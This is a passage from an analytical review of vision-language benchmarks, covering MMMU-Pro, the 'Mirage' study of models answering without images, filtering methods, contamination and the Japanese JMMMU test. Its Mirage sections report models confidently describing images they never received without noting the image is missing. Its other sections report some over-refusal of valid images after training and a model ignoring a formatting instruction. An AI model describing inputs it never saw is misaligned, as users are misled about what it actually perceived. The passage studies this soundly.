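GPT-4o reached 92.3% on this measure but answered only 49.7% of the vision-only questions correctly. The contrast is less striking given that GPT-4o answered only 54.0% correctly when it received the text separately, so the format accounts for at most about 4 points of its failures. A score of 92.3% also means an error in about one character in 13, which could matter if the character is a digit or a minus sign.

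Results from the other models are better evidence that copying text is not enough. LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open-weight model, copied the questions almost as accurately as GPT-4o mini (87.8% against 89.6%) and scored almost as well when given the text separately (38.0% against 39.9%). In the vision-only setting, however, it scored 24.0% and GPT-4o mini scored 35.2%. Most of that gap must have come from something other than text recognition or subject knowledge.

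Yue and colleagues then told the models to write out the question before solving it. GPT-4o scored 49.7% with this instruction and 49.4% without it, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 24.0% and 23.8%. The largest gain was about 3 points, for InternVL2-40B. Such small gains are a little surprising, because a model that has copied the question correctly has the same text as in the ten-option setting.

The MMMU-Pro paper attributes the loss to models' trouble combining text and figure when both are in one picture. In one history item, GPT-4o chose the League of Nations because it focused on an image of the First World War and missed the context of the Second World War and the United Nations. In another item, it set up an optimisation problem correctly but misread which region of the graph satisfied the constraints. GPT-4o also wrote shorter replies in the vision-only setting, with more description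 of the question and less analysis. A simpler explanation for part of the loss may be that the encoder passes on less of the figure's detail when the figure shares the screenshot with the question and up to ten options.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether a different encoder would help. They trained two otherwise identical models, one with SigLIP, an encoder that learns from images paired with text, and one with DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The DINOv2 model scored 17.4% in the vision-only setting and the SigLIP model 16.7%, while SigLIP was slightly ahead on MMMU. They see this as a reason to work on encoders that learn more from images themselves. That may be a good idea, but this result is weak support for it, because a difference of 0.7 points on 1,730 questions is well within the noise and both scores are close to the 12.4% expected from guessing.

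### Written-out reasoning helps some subjects more than others

Models generally did better when the prompt told them to think step by step. Among the examples the paper discusses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most, going from 42.7% to 55.0% on questions with ten answer options. The gains varied widely by discipline. For GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning added 14.5 points in technology and engineering and 8.2 in science, but only 1.6 in art and design. This may be because engineering questions often need a chain of calculations, while a question about a painting may depend on recognising it.

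LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained only 2.3 points in technology and engineering and lost 17.1 in art and design. Yue and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps less where a question calls for subjective interpretation, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-4o gained slightly on the same questions. Some models may instead be bad at following the longer instruction, which is how Yue and colleagues explain a large drop by VILA-1.5-40B. A model that rambles and never states its answer in the required form loses points even on art questions it could otherwise answer.

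Because of these differences, Yue and colleagues ran both prompts and reported each model's better result. This is fair to models that handle one prompt badly, but two scores in the same column may come from different prompts.

### What GPT-4o got wrong

Yue and colleagues classified 60 of GPT-4o's errors in the vision-only setting. Reasoning errors made up 46%, compared with 26% in the earlier analysis of GPT-4V on MMMU. Even among the perception errors, misread text was not the main problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that models struggle to get from accurate perception to complex reasoning that uses both text and image.

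The increase is probably real. With samples of 60 and 150 errors, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. But the cause is uncertain, because three things changed at once. GPT-4o is a newer model than GPT-4V, the filter had removed many questions that a model could answer from memory, and the format was different. Most of these errors probably have little to do with the format, since GPT-4o also failed 46% of the questions when it received the text separately. A better test would have used only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly with ten options and then failed as screenshots. The authors examined individual examples of such cases, including the League of Nations item, but didn't count them.

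### An estimated human score

Nobody has tested people on MMMU-Pro the way Yue and colleagues tested them on MMMU. The paper gives human scores of 73.0%, 80.8% and 85.4% for the low, middle and high groups, but the authors calculated these from the students' earlier MMMU answers to the 577 questions that the two tests share.

For the middle group, the students had shown their working on 532 questions but not on the other 45. The authors assumed that the answers with working would stay the same with ten options, and treated the other 45 as guesses. The students got 12 of those 45 right with the original options, and the authors estimated that they would get about 4 right with ten. This lowers the score from 474 correct answers to about 466, or from 82.1% to 80.8%. The authors also used 80.8% for the vision-only setting, reasoning that people read a question equally well in a screenshot.

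The screenshot assumption seems safe, apart from the occasional blurred photograph, but the assumption about the options is more doubtful. Students who write out their working can still make a mistake, and with four options they may notice that their result isn't listed and correct it. A list of ten options is more likely to include the wrong result. The estimate can't account for this, so the real human score could be several points lower.

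### Scores in late 2026

The strongest models now score far above the 2024 results. In late November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both scored 89% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 88% on Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, a leaderboard whose publisher runs the tests itself. With 1,730 questions, a score of 89% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the three models are statistically tied.

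In Vals AI's four-option tests, GPT-4o scored 64.0%, close to the 64.7% in the original paper, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.6% in September 2026. Corrected for guessing, this is a rise from about 52% to about 88%. Vals AI used a step-by-step prompt and gave each model one attempt per question.

Laboratories' own figures are harder to compare, and some launches no longer include the test. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for dozens of benchmarks but not for MMMU-Pro. LLM Reference's *MMMU Pro* page, which collects published scores and their settings, lists Google's own score for Gemini 3.5 Flash as 83.6% without tools. Vals AI measured 88.3% for the same model with four answer options. If Google used ten options, easier guessing in the four-option test would explain about 2 points of the difference. For GPT-5.5, the LLM Reference page lists 83.2% with tools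 such as Python, which lets a model run calculations or enlarge part of an image. It keeps that score separate from the 88.3% GPT-5.5 scored in Vals AI's test.

Other settings can matter much more. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.6% in Vals AI's test but only 68.0% with ten options on Interfaze's *Multimodal understanding*, a leaderboard on which the company ranks its own model first. Guessing explains only about 2 points of that gap. In Vals AI's results, Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.8%, slightly below chance, while Qwen 3.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family, scored 81.9%. The lower score almost certainly reflects a technical failure, such as replies that hit a length limit before giving an answer.

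Interfaze's figures are still useful for comparing the two formats, because each model was tested on both under the same conditions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 67.2% in the vision-only setting, less than a point below its ten-option score, and Grok 4.3 lost 1.5 points. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 5.8 points, more than GPT-4o did in 2024. So the screenshot format is no longer much of an obstacle for some models, though evidence from one vendor isn't conclusive.

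A score of 89% leaves 11 points, or about 190 questions, some of which are probably faulty. In the audit by Yuan and colleagues, 27.8% of the items that every model failed had a wrong key or another defect. If the rate is similar here, about 3 of the 11 points are unattainable, leaving about 8. This estimate is rough because the audit covered many other benchmarks, but it suggests that MMMU-Pro can no longer separate the best models well. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' account of its methods, lists MMMU-Pro among the company's additional evaluations, outside the main index.

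Newer tests of visual work leave models more room to improve. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer 161 questions about scientific images and can run code and inspect the images with tools. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 64% of the questions correctly in all three attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind test in which models use architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans to produce reports, spreadsheets or marked-up images. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57% of the available credit on the harder grading criteria. These figures aren't comparable with MMMU-Pro accuracy, because VIALS-AA requires a correct answer on all three attempts and MKA gives partial credit for a finished piece of work.

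## Testing MMMU-Pro with the images removed

When Yue and colleagues filtered MMMU-Pro, they could remove only the questions that text-only models of 2024 could answer. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University gave four newer, leading vision-language models the questions from MMMU-Pro and five other benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, and they tended to describe the missing images as if they had received them.

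### Descriptions of missing images

Asadi and colleagues define the mirage effect as a model describing an image it never received, without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image is missing. They distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model adds false details, such as an invented citation in an essay, to a task it has otherwise understood.

To measure the effect, they wrote 200 open-ended questions about images and gave them to models without the images. Asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. On average, the current models they tested confidently answered as if they could see an image more than 60% of the time. Telling the models to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100%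 for most of them.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-5 judged the replies, and any reply that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed doubt counted as a mirage. The questions also imply that an image exists, for example by asking which fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque et al., 2026) measured rates of 57.3–75.0% for 14 models on a dataset that included blank and unrelated images. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports a much lower rate from a student's study at Carnegie Mellon University, where Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases.

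### The mirage score

A model can describe a missing image and still get the answer wrong. Asadi and colleagues therefore also calculate a mirage score, which is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions correctly without the images, or 47.9%, and scored 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is

0.479 / 0.760 = 0.63

This ratio includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 80% on a set of yes/no questions and learns nothing from their text. Without the images, it will still get half of them right by guessing, so its mirage score will also be about 0.63. This matters for VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks in the study, because Asadi and colleagues used only yes/no questions from it.

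Asadi and colleagues describe the MMMU-Pro questions as having four options. Correcting both of GPT-5.1's scores for guessing among four options gives 30.6% without images and 68.0% with them, and the mirage score falls to 0.45. But MMMU-Pro's main version has up to ten options. If they used that version, the chance level is 12.8% and the corrected mirage score is 0.56. The table gives accuracies in percent, followed by the three versions of the mirage score.

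| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected, four options | Corrected, ten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

One of the main claims in the *Mirage* paper is that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy that images added, or equivalently, that every mirage score is above 0.5. After the four-option correction, the claim holds on MMMU-Pro only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ten options, it also holds for GPT-5.1 but not for Gemini 3 Pro.

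Without the images, each of the three models answered more than 770 questions correctly, far more than the 430 or so expected from guessing among four options. These scores are high for a benchmark that had already been filtered to remove questions models could answer from the text alone.

### Telling the model to guess

The main test used the same prompt with and without images. The prompt told the model to answer "based on the provided image(s)" and to select exactly one option, so a model that pointed out the missing image instead of choosing would disobey the instructions. Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 with a second prompt, which added that the image had been removed and that the model should take its best guess.

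GPT-5.1 scored lower with the second prompt than with the first on all three benchmarks used to compare them. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. If the prompts were equivalent, a split this uneven would happen about once in a thousand times.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess works cautiously from the information in the question, while a model that proceeds as if it had an image also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. That is possible, but they don't identify the patterns. The word "guess" may instead lead a model to put less effort into the problem, and the added sentence also asked for a written reason, which the first prompt didn't. The result comes from one model and one wording. Still, benchmark designers often look for text-solvable questions by asking a model to guess, and the result suggests that this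 may miss some.

Some benchmarks do contain patterns that a model can learn. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, with the images removed. On a held-out test set, it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training probably didn't include the questions. But the comparison favours the small model, because it was trained on questions from the same source as the test. The result shows that many ReXVQA answers can be predicted from the text, but it doesn't show that the other models had learned to do this.

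### B-Clean and the role of luck

Asadi and colleagues propose a filtering method called B-Clean. It first tests every model in a comparison on the whole benchmark without images. It then drops every question that at least one model answers correctly and tests the models on the remaining questions with the images. An optional step trains a text-only model to find more questions to drop, but they didn't use it here.

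Without images, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 858 and Gemini 3 Pro 772. Removing every question that at least one model answered correctly without images eliminated 75.3% of the set and left 428 questions. On those 428, with the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1%, down from 76.0% on the full set, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.8%, down from 81.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.2%, compared with 68.0% on the full set.

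A single lucky answer from one model is enough to remove a question. If three models guessed at random and independently among four options, the share removed would be

1 − 0.75³ = 0.58

Three models guessing at random would still remove 58% of the benchmark, or about 1,000 questions. The actual figure is 75%, which exceeds this by much less than one might expect from a test of whether questions need their images.

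The 17-point difference understates the share of text-solvable questions, because lucky guesses would have removed many of those too. A better estimate assumes that at least one model can answer a share u of the questions from the text and that all three guess independently on the rest, which leaves a share of (1 − u) × 0.75³. Since 24.7% were left, u is about 41%. On this estimate, around 715 questions were text-solvable, and lucky guesses removed nearly 590 more, which is 45% of all the questions removed.

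This calculation is rough. With ten options, luck would account for only about 17% of the removals, and u would be about 63%. Models also tend to make the same guesses. If all three always did, luck alone would remove only 25% of the questions, and u would be about 67% even with four options. Still, removal by B-Clean is weak evidence that a particular question can be answered without its image.

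The lower scores after filtering are also hard to interpret. Questions that a model can answer without the image are probably easier than average with it, so removing them lowers scores even if the models use every image properly. The filter tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that reasons correctly will fail them. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, the three models scored 61.5–68.8% on the full benchmark but only 15.4–23.2% on the filtered set, even with the images provided. Random guessing would give 20%, so the filter seems to have selected questions that mislead the models, as well as questions that need an image.

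Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on MMMU-Pro is odd in another way. Its score of 68.0% on the full benchmark is about 1,176 correct answers, and its 68.2% on the 428 remaining questions is 292. That leaves about 884 correct answers on the 1,302 removed questions, only 26 more than the model got right without any images. If the two scores come from the same setting, either the images made the model fail many questions it had answered correctly without them, or it failed nearly all the other removed questions while doing well on the supposedly harder ones that were left. The scores more likely come from different settings, such as different numbers of answer options.

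Asadi and colleagues also report that the filter changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved ahead of GPT-5.1, but by only 1.1 points. With 428 questions, the margin of error on that gap is about 6 points if the two scores are independent. The change on MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark, was similarly small.

Yuan and colleagues used a filter that is much less sensitive to luck. They gave each question without its image to five models, eight times per model. For most question types, they removed a question only if the average accuracy was above 50%. Even if each model picked one of four options at random and repeated it eight times, the filter would remove only about 10% of questions. In practice, it removed 40.7% of the questions in their pool of 18 benchmarks. On the original MMMU, the average accuracy without images was 51.2%.

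After this filter and two later ones, the ranking of 27 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Some agreement is guaranteed because the remaining questions come from the original pool. But the high correlation suggests that text shortcuts mostly raise all models' scores and affect their ranking less.

### Why models answer without an image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the way these models learn. During training, a model sees an image and a question and receives a penalty, called the loss, that is larger the less probability it gave to the right answer. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images. The difference in their average loss is

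H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here A is the answer, Q is the question and V is the image. H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image. The difference, I(A; V | Q), is the information the image adds. If the text of the training questions nearly determines the answers, this difference is close to zero, and training does little to teach a model to use the image.

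The training data also normally contains no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples, using blank and wrong images with a refusal as the correct reply. Across ten base models, this and an earlier training stage cut the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. On MMStar, a benchmark that the models hadn't trained on, accuracy with the correct images stayed within a point of the original. However, the models sometimes refused valid images too, at rates of 3.5–25.0% across four training runs of one model. Training can therefore change at least part of the tendency to answer without an image, without necessarily making a model much worse at answering questions about real images.

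It is harder to tell whether models also answer this way when they have the image. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They labelled a reply as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and as non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, said it was uncertain or couldn't answer. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the label from the model's internal activity while it has the image. To keep the probes from relying on a question's topic, they paired different wordings of the same question that had led to different labels.

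On MMMU-Pro, the basic linear probes were right 65.0% of the time for Ovis and 57.8% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the replies reached 57.7% and 54.8%, so the internal signal is weak on this benchmark, especially in Qwen, the larger model. The signal was clearer on VQA-RAD, where the probes reached 75.0% and 72.0%. Probes that used the change in internal activity when the image was added reached 90.8% and 79.4% on MMMU-Pro. These scores are less impressive than they look because the labels also come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

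Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model works out the answer from the text without using visual information. In the other, it forms a false internal representation of an image and answers from that. Their evidence is that GPT-5-mini judged 98% of the mirage-like cases in VQA-RAD to need the image, compared with 58% in MMMU-Pro, where the text more often reveals the answer. They present this as a hypothesis because their results are correlational. The labels are also uncertain, because a model that can solve a question from either the text or the image may well give the same answer with and without the image, even if it used the image when it had one.

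### Contamination

Some of the correct answers given without images could come from memory. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA when the prompt named the benchmark. They take this as a sign that models have learned a benchmark's patterns or seen some of its questions. They don't report this comparison for MMMU-Pro, though their MMMU-Pro prompt did name the benchmark.

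Anthropic provides more direct evidence for MMMU-Pro. It left the benchmark out of its published results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of contamination it couldn't resolve, according to *Section 6*, a third-party summary of the company's report on the model. *Benchmark Contamination*, a page of the same summary, adds that the problem affected a large fraction of the images. Anthropic couldn't measure how much the contamination had changed the score because equivalent new versions of the questions were hard to create.

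Many of MMMU's questions come from textbooks and websites, so a model may have seen a diagram on its original page without seeing the benchmark. Finding the image in the training data therefore doesn't prove that the model has memorised the answer. If the model did memorise the answer together with the image, a test without images might not detect it, because the model may need the image to recall the answer.

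Looking for a suspicious rise in a model's text-only score can miss contamination. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions from MMStar. After three passes through the questions, one version of LLaVA-1.5 improved from 37.8% to 50.7% with images, but its score without images fell from 19.4% to 8.7%.

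Their own method edits the image so that a different option becomes correct. The contaminated LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.0% on the edited questions, while the uncontaminated one scored 69.3%. Image generators still render text and complicated shapes poorly, so this method would be difficult to apply to MMMU-Pro's tables and diagrams.

Good test-taking can also explain much of a model's score without images, even when there is no contamination. On *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese exam questions, proprietary models averaged 51.5% without the images, about 21 points lower than with them but still about twice the chance level of 25.9%. The models typically reached correct answers by ruling out options, using subject knowledge or guessing.

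### Whether models use the images they have

Some readers took the Stanford results as evidence against the models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the paper "damning" in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), an essay on the history of the problem, treats the results as evidence against the benchmarks instead. Researchers had already found in 2017 that a model without access to the images could answer 67% of the yes/no questions in a popular visual test.

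The second reading fits the evidence better. All three models had failed the 428 questions that remained after B-Clean when the images were removed, but they scored 67–73% on them with the images. Some of that is luck, since a second attempt without images would also get some questions right, but probably closer to 25% than to 70%, so the images must have helped with many of them. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

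The essay also predicts that the problem will get worse as models learn more, because they will be able to answer more questions from knowledge alone. It cites a rise in the mirage rate from 43% for GPT-4.1 to 93.5% for GPT-5.1, but that rate measures how often a model describes a missing image, not how often it answers correctly. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. GPT-4 scored about 34% on MMMU without images in 2023, below the 51.2% that Yuan and colleagues measured in 2026. But on MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro answered 86 fewer questions without images than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it scored 13 points higher with them.

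How much the image matters varies widely between tests. Ahmed and colleagues found that images added between 1.2 and 77.3 points of accuracy in ten domains, from medical scans to documents. On the Korean benchmark KMMMU, Lee and colleagues found that removing the images cut Gemini 3 Flash's score from 45.2% to 20.4% and GPT-5-Mini's from 21.3% to 9.8%. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports an even larger effect for six open-weight models on a benchmark designed to resist text shortcuts. On its basic questions, the models scored 40–69% with the image and 5–9% without it.

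## JMMMU: translated questions beside new Japanese ones

People in Japan who use a vision-language model need it to read Japanese and to know about Japan, but MMMU tests neither ability. In 2024 Onohara and colleagues built JMMMU to measure the two separately. It has 1,320 questions and 1,118 images. The team translated 720 of the questions from MMMU and wrote the other 600 on Japanese art, heritage, and history, and on world history as Japanese textbooks cover it.

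The translated questions also exist in English, so the difference between a model's English and Japanese scores on them estimates how much worse it does when asked in Japanese. The new questions test local knowledge, mainly of heritage. They exist only in Japanese, so a low score could come from poor Japanese or missing knowledge. But if two models do equally well on the translated questions, they probably read Japanese about equally well, so a large gap between them on the new questions likely comes from what they know.

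### Choosing and translating the questions

Onohara and colleagues started with MMMU's 900 validation questions. They dropped six subjects they judged particularly unfamiliar to Japanese people: art, art theory, geography, history, literature and sociology. They kept the other 24, including biology, accounting and electronics, because Japanese courses in these subjects have similar content.

Nineteen university students, including the authors, prepared the questions. All had native-level Japanese and expert knowledge of the relevant fields. GPT-4o drafted each translation, and a student then made the wording natural and checked that the technical terms were the ones used in Japan. The students also used an image editor to replace the English text in the pictures with Japanese. They converted prices at $1 to ¥100, which keeps the arithmetic simple and gives yen amounts with a typical number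 of digits.

Sorting questions by subject is coarse, because a mostly general subject can still contain local material. *Global MMLU* (2024), a study of cultural bias in the text-only MMLU, found that 28% of MMLU's questions require culturally sensitive knowledge. One of JMMMU's translated finance questions is about the real return on the stock market in 1932, presumably the American market. This doesn't matter if the picture supplies the figures, but some of the 720 translated questions may favour models with more knowledge of the United States.

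### The new questions

Each of the four new subjects has 150 questions. Most of the pictures come from Wikimedia Commons, a public archive of free images.

In one heritage question, shown in Onohara and colleagues' slides, the solver has to name the castle in a photograph, choosing from Nagoya, Hirosaki, Hikone and Matsumoto. The text gives no hint, because the team tried to keep the wording simple and to avoid options that stand out. Answering takes no reasoning beyond recognising the castle, and a solver who doesn't recognise it has to guess.

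The answer keys probably contain some mistakes. *JMMMU-Pro* corrected one of the Japanese art questions. In *JAMMEval*, Sugiura, Maeda and colleagues (2026) reviewed seven other Japanese tests with pictures and found wrong answers, ambiguous questions and questions that don't need the image. They could keep more than half the questions unchanged in only two of the tests. Both had a checking stage when they were built, and one is the only multiple-choice test of the seven. JMMMU also uses multiple choice for nearly all its questions, which makes ambiguous answers less likely.

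### What asking in Japanese cost

The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 2024 models. The last column averages the three Japanese subjects, leaving out world history.

| Model | Translated items, in English | Translated items, in Japanese | New items | New items without world history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.1 | 51.8 | 66.7 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.1 | 44.2 | 60.3 | 55.1 |
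| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.1 | 50.6 | 51.0 | 46.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.1 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 34.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 45.7 | 37.1 | 43.2 | 39.6 |
| Pangea-7B | 35.9 | 33.6 | 47.0 | 40.4 |
| EvoVLM JP v2 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 45.2 | 42.0 |
| LLaVA CALM2 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 41.5 | 39.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 29.9 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o without images | 44.9 | 40.3 | 35.5 | 33.3 |
| Random choice | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

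These scores are now history, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% on the new items in December 2025.

All 19 models that received the images did worse on the translated questions in Japanese than in English, by 4.3 points on average. For many open-weight models, the drop was a large part of their score above chance. Phi-3.5 Vision, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 39.2% to 30.8%, or from about 19% to 8% after correcting for guessing. GPT-4o dropped 0.3 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.5. With 720 questions, the margin of error on such a difference is about 4 points, so neither model clearly did worse in Japanese.

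Onohara and colleagues attribute the drop purely to language, since the questions are otherwise the same. That is mostly right, but MMMU had been public since 2023, and seeing some of its questions during training would help a model only in English. Translation errors would also widen the gap.

The JMMMU paper also concludes that training on Japanese data protects a model from the drop in score from English to Japanese, because the two Japanese models, EvoVLM JP v2 and LLaVA CALM2, lost at most 1.7 points. LLaVA CALM2 is weak evidence for this because it scored only about 5 points above chance in English, so it had little room to drop. LLaVA-1.6-13B, which has no official support for Japanese, had the same English score and lost only 0.9 points. EvoVLM JP v2 is better evidence because it scored 33.9% in English, and Idefics2-8B, which scored 35.1%, lost 7.5 points.

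GPT-4o's English score of 52.1% is 17 points below the 69.1% that OpenAI reported for the full validation set. Onohara and colleagues attribute the gap to the 24 subjects they kept, which are harder than average. That can't explain the whole gap, because even if GPT-4o had answered all 180 dropped questions correctly, scoring 52.1% on the other 720 would give it only 61.7% overall. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the prompt, which told the models to answer directly without reasoning.

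### Questions that GPT-4o got right in only one language

GPT-4o scored almost the same in English and Japanese on the translated questions, but it answered 28.6% of them correctly in only one language. Those were split almost evenly between questions it got right only in English and questions it got right only in Japanese.

Guessing could account for most of this. Suppose GPT-4o knew the same 36% of the answers in both languages, roughly its score after correction for guessing, and guessed separately in each language on the rest. With four options, it would be right in exactly one language on about 24% of the questions. Guessing probably contributes less than that, since a model may well make the same guess in both languages.

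When Onohara and colleagues read the replies, they found another cause. In Japanese, GPT-4o often ignored the instruction to answer directly and wrote out its reasoning first. For about 70% of the questions it answered correctly only in Japanese, it had written out its reasoning in the Japanese version but not the English one. The scoring program could still find an answer in these replies and accepted them, so ignoring the instruction raised GPT-4o's Japanese score.

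Those cases make up about 10% of the translated questions. If GPT-4o had failed all of them when answering directly, it would have scored about 42% in Japanese, which is about 10 points below its English score instead of 0.3. The 10-point gap is an upper limit, because GPT-4o would have got some of them right anyway. A separate test supports the explanation. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o improved significantly on JMMMU, while no open-weight model gained more than 1.5 points.

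The language of the instruction also affected scores. Onohara and colleagues kept the questions in Japanese but switched the instruction, which told models to answer directly, to English. Pangea-7B, a model trained on 39 languages, did notably better on the translated questions, because with the Japanese instruction it had often failed to give its answer in the required form. The original scoring program, like MMMU's, picked a random option for such replies, while the version released in December 2025 marks them wrong. GPT-4o also did better on the new questions with the English instruction, but Onohara and colleagues couldn't identify why.

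### Translating the text and the pictures

Many non-English benchmarks translate the question but leave the picture in English. To see whether this matters, Onohara and colleagues took 360 items whose text and picture both needed translation, and gave each to 18 models in three versions: all in English, with only the text in Japanese, and with both in Japanese. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models.

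| Model | All in English | Japanese text | Japanese text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.1 | 55.3 | 53.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.6 | 56.4 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.6 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.0 | 38.3 | 35.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 43.9 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| CogVLM2-19B | 32.8 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| LLaVA CALM2 | 29.4 | 28.3 | 31.4 |

Translating the text lowered the 18 models' average score by 1.8 points, and translating the picture as well lowered it by another 0.9. Translating the picture lowered the scores of 11 models, raised those of four and left three unchanged. Onohara and colleagues conclude that translating only the text could bias an evaluation, though they describe the trends as complex and leave a rigorous study to others.

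The effect of changing the pictures is hard to distinguish from noise. No model's score moved by more than 3.1 points, while the margin of error on a difference is about 5.5 points with 360 items, assuming a model's answers change between versions as often as GPT-4o's changed between languages. Translating the text changed some scores by more than this margin. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, lost 8.4 points and GPT-4o gained 7.2.

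Onohara and colleagues again explain GPT-4o's higher score in Japanese by pointing to the reasoning it wrote out against instructions. The model almost certainly didn't understand the questions better in Japanese. Many of the 360 items contain tables of numbers, so writing out the steps would have helped. The measured difference between languages therefore depends partly on how closely each model followed instructions.

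### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Japanese subjects

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 52.1% on the English versions of the translated questions, and their scores on the Japanese versions were 1.2 points apart. On the new questions, GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Claude 51.0%, a 15.7-point gap that is well outside the margin of error of about 5.5 points. Onohara and colleagues conclude that a model's skill in Japanese and its understanding of Japanese culture need separate tests.

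Claude may have known some of the answers but declined to give them. Anthropic warned in its documentation for the Claude 3 models that Claude refuses to name people in images, and its current guide, *Vision*, still has this rule. A question that shows a portrait and asks who it is would therefore measure Anthropic's policy rather than Claude's knowledge. The scoring program would usually have treated a refusal as a random guess.

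But refusals don't fit the pattern of scores. Portraits of historical figures appear mainly in the history subjects, where the gap was only 4.0 points for Japanese history (58.7% against 54.7%) and 13.4 points for world history. The largest gaps were in Japanese art, where GPT-4o scored 60.7% and Claude 39.3%, and in heritage, with 70.7% and 46.7%. Heritage questions are about places and buildings, so a rule against naming people should rarely affect them. Claude may have refused to identify some figures in woodblock prints, but most of the gap probably reflects a difference in knowledge.

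The reason for Claude's weaker knowledge is harder to determine because neither company disclosed its training data in detail. The pictures mostly come from Wikimedia Commons, where a photograph of a castle usually has a caption with its name, so one model may have been trained on more of these pages than the other.

### Models trained on Japanese data

Among open-weight models, Pangea-7B and EvoVLM JP v2 scored highest on the new questions, with 47.0% and 45.2%. LLaVA CALM2, also trained on Japanese data, scored 41.5%, below several models with no special training in Japanese. World history makes the comparison less clear because it is the least Japanese of the four subjects. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 68.0% in world history but only 30.7–37.3% in the others. Without world history, the three models trained on Japanese data are the top three open-weight models, although LLaVA-1.6-34B is too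 close behind for the order to be certain.

Comparing models with similar scores on the translated questions gives clearer evidence. In an early version of the paper, Onohara and colleagues compared three models that scored between 30.8% and 32.2% on those questions in Japanese. On the new questions, Phi-3 Vision, which doesn't officially support Japanese, scored 26.5%. Phi-3.5 Vision, whose underlying language model does support it, scored 34.3%, and EvoVLM JP v2 scored 45.2%. The three models also differ in other ways, so training data may not explain the whole gap. LLaVA CALM2 also outscored LLaVA-1.6-13B on the three Japanese subjects, by 39.8% to 29.3%.

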